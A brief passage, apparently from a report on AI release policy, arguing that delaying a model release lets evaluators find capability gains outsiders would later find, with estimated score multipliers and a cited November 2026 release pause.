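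Delaying a release helps with both kinds of model, because the developer still has every option open. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Evaluators can use such a delay to find gains that outsiders would otherwise find after release. If they worked as effectively as those outsiders, three months would multiply the measured score by 1.8 under steady growth and by 3.6 under saturation. They could not find gains from techniques not yet invented, so a developer about to publish weights would still need a margin for those.
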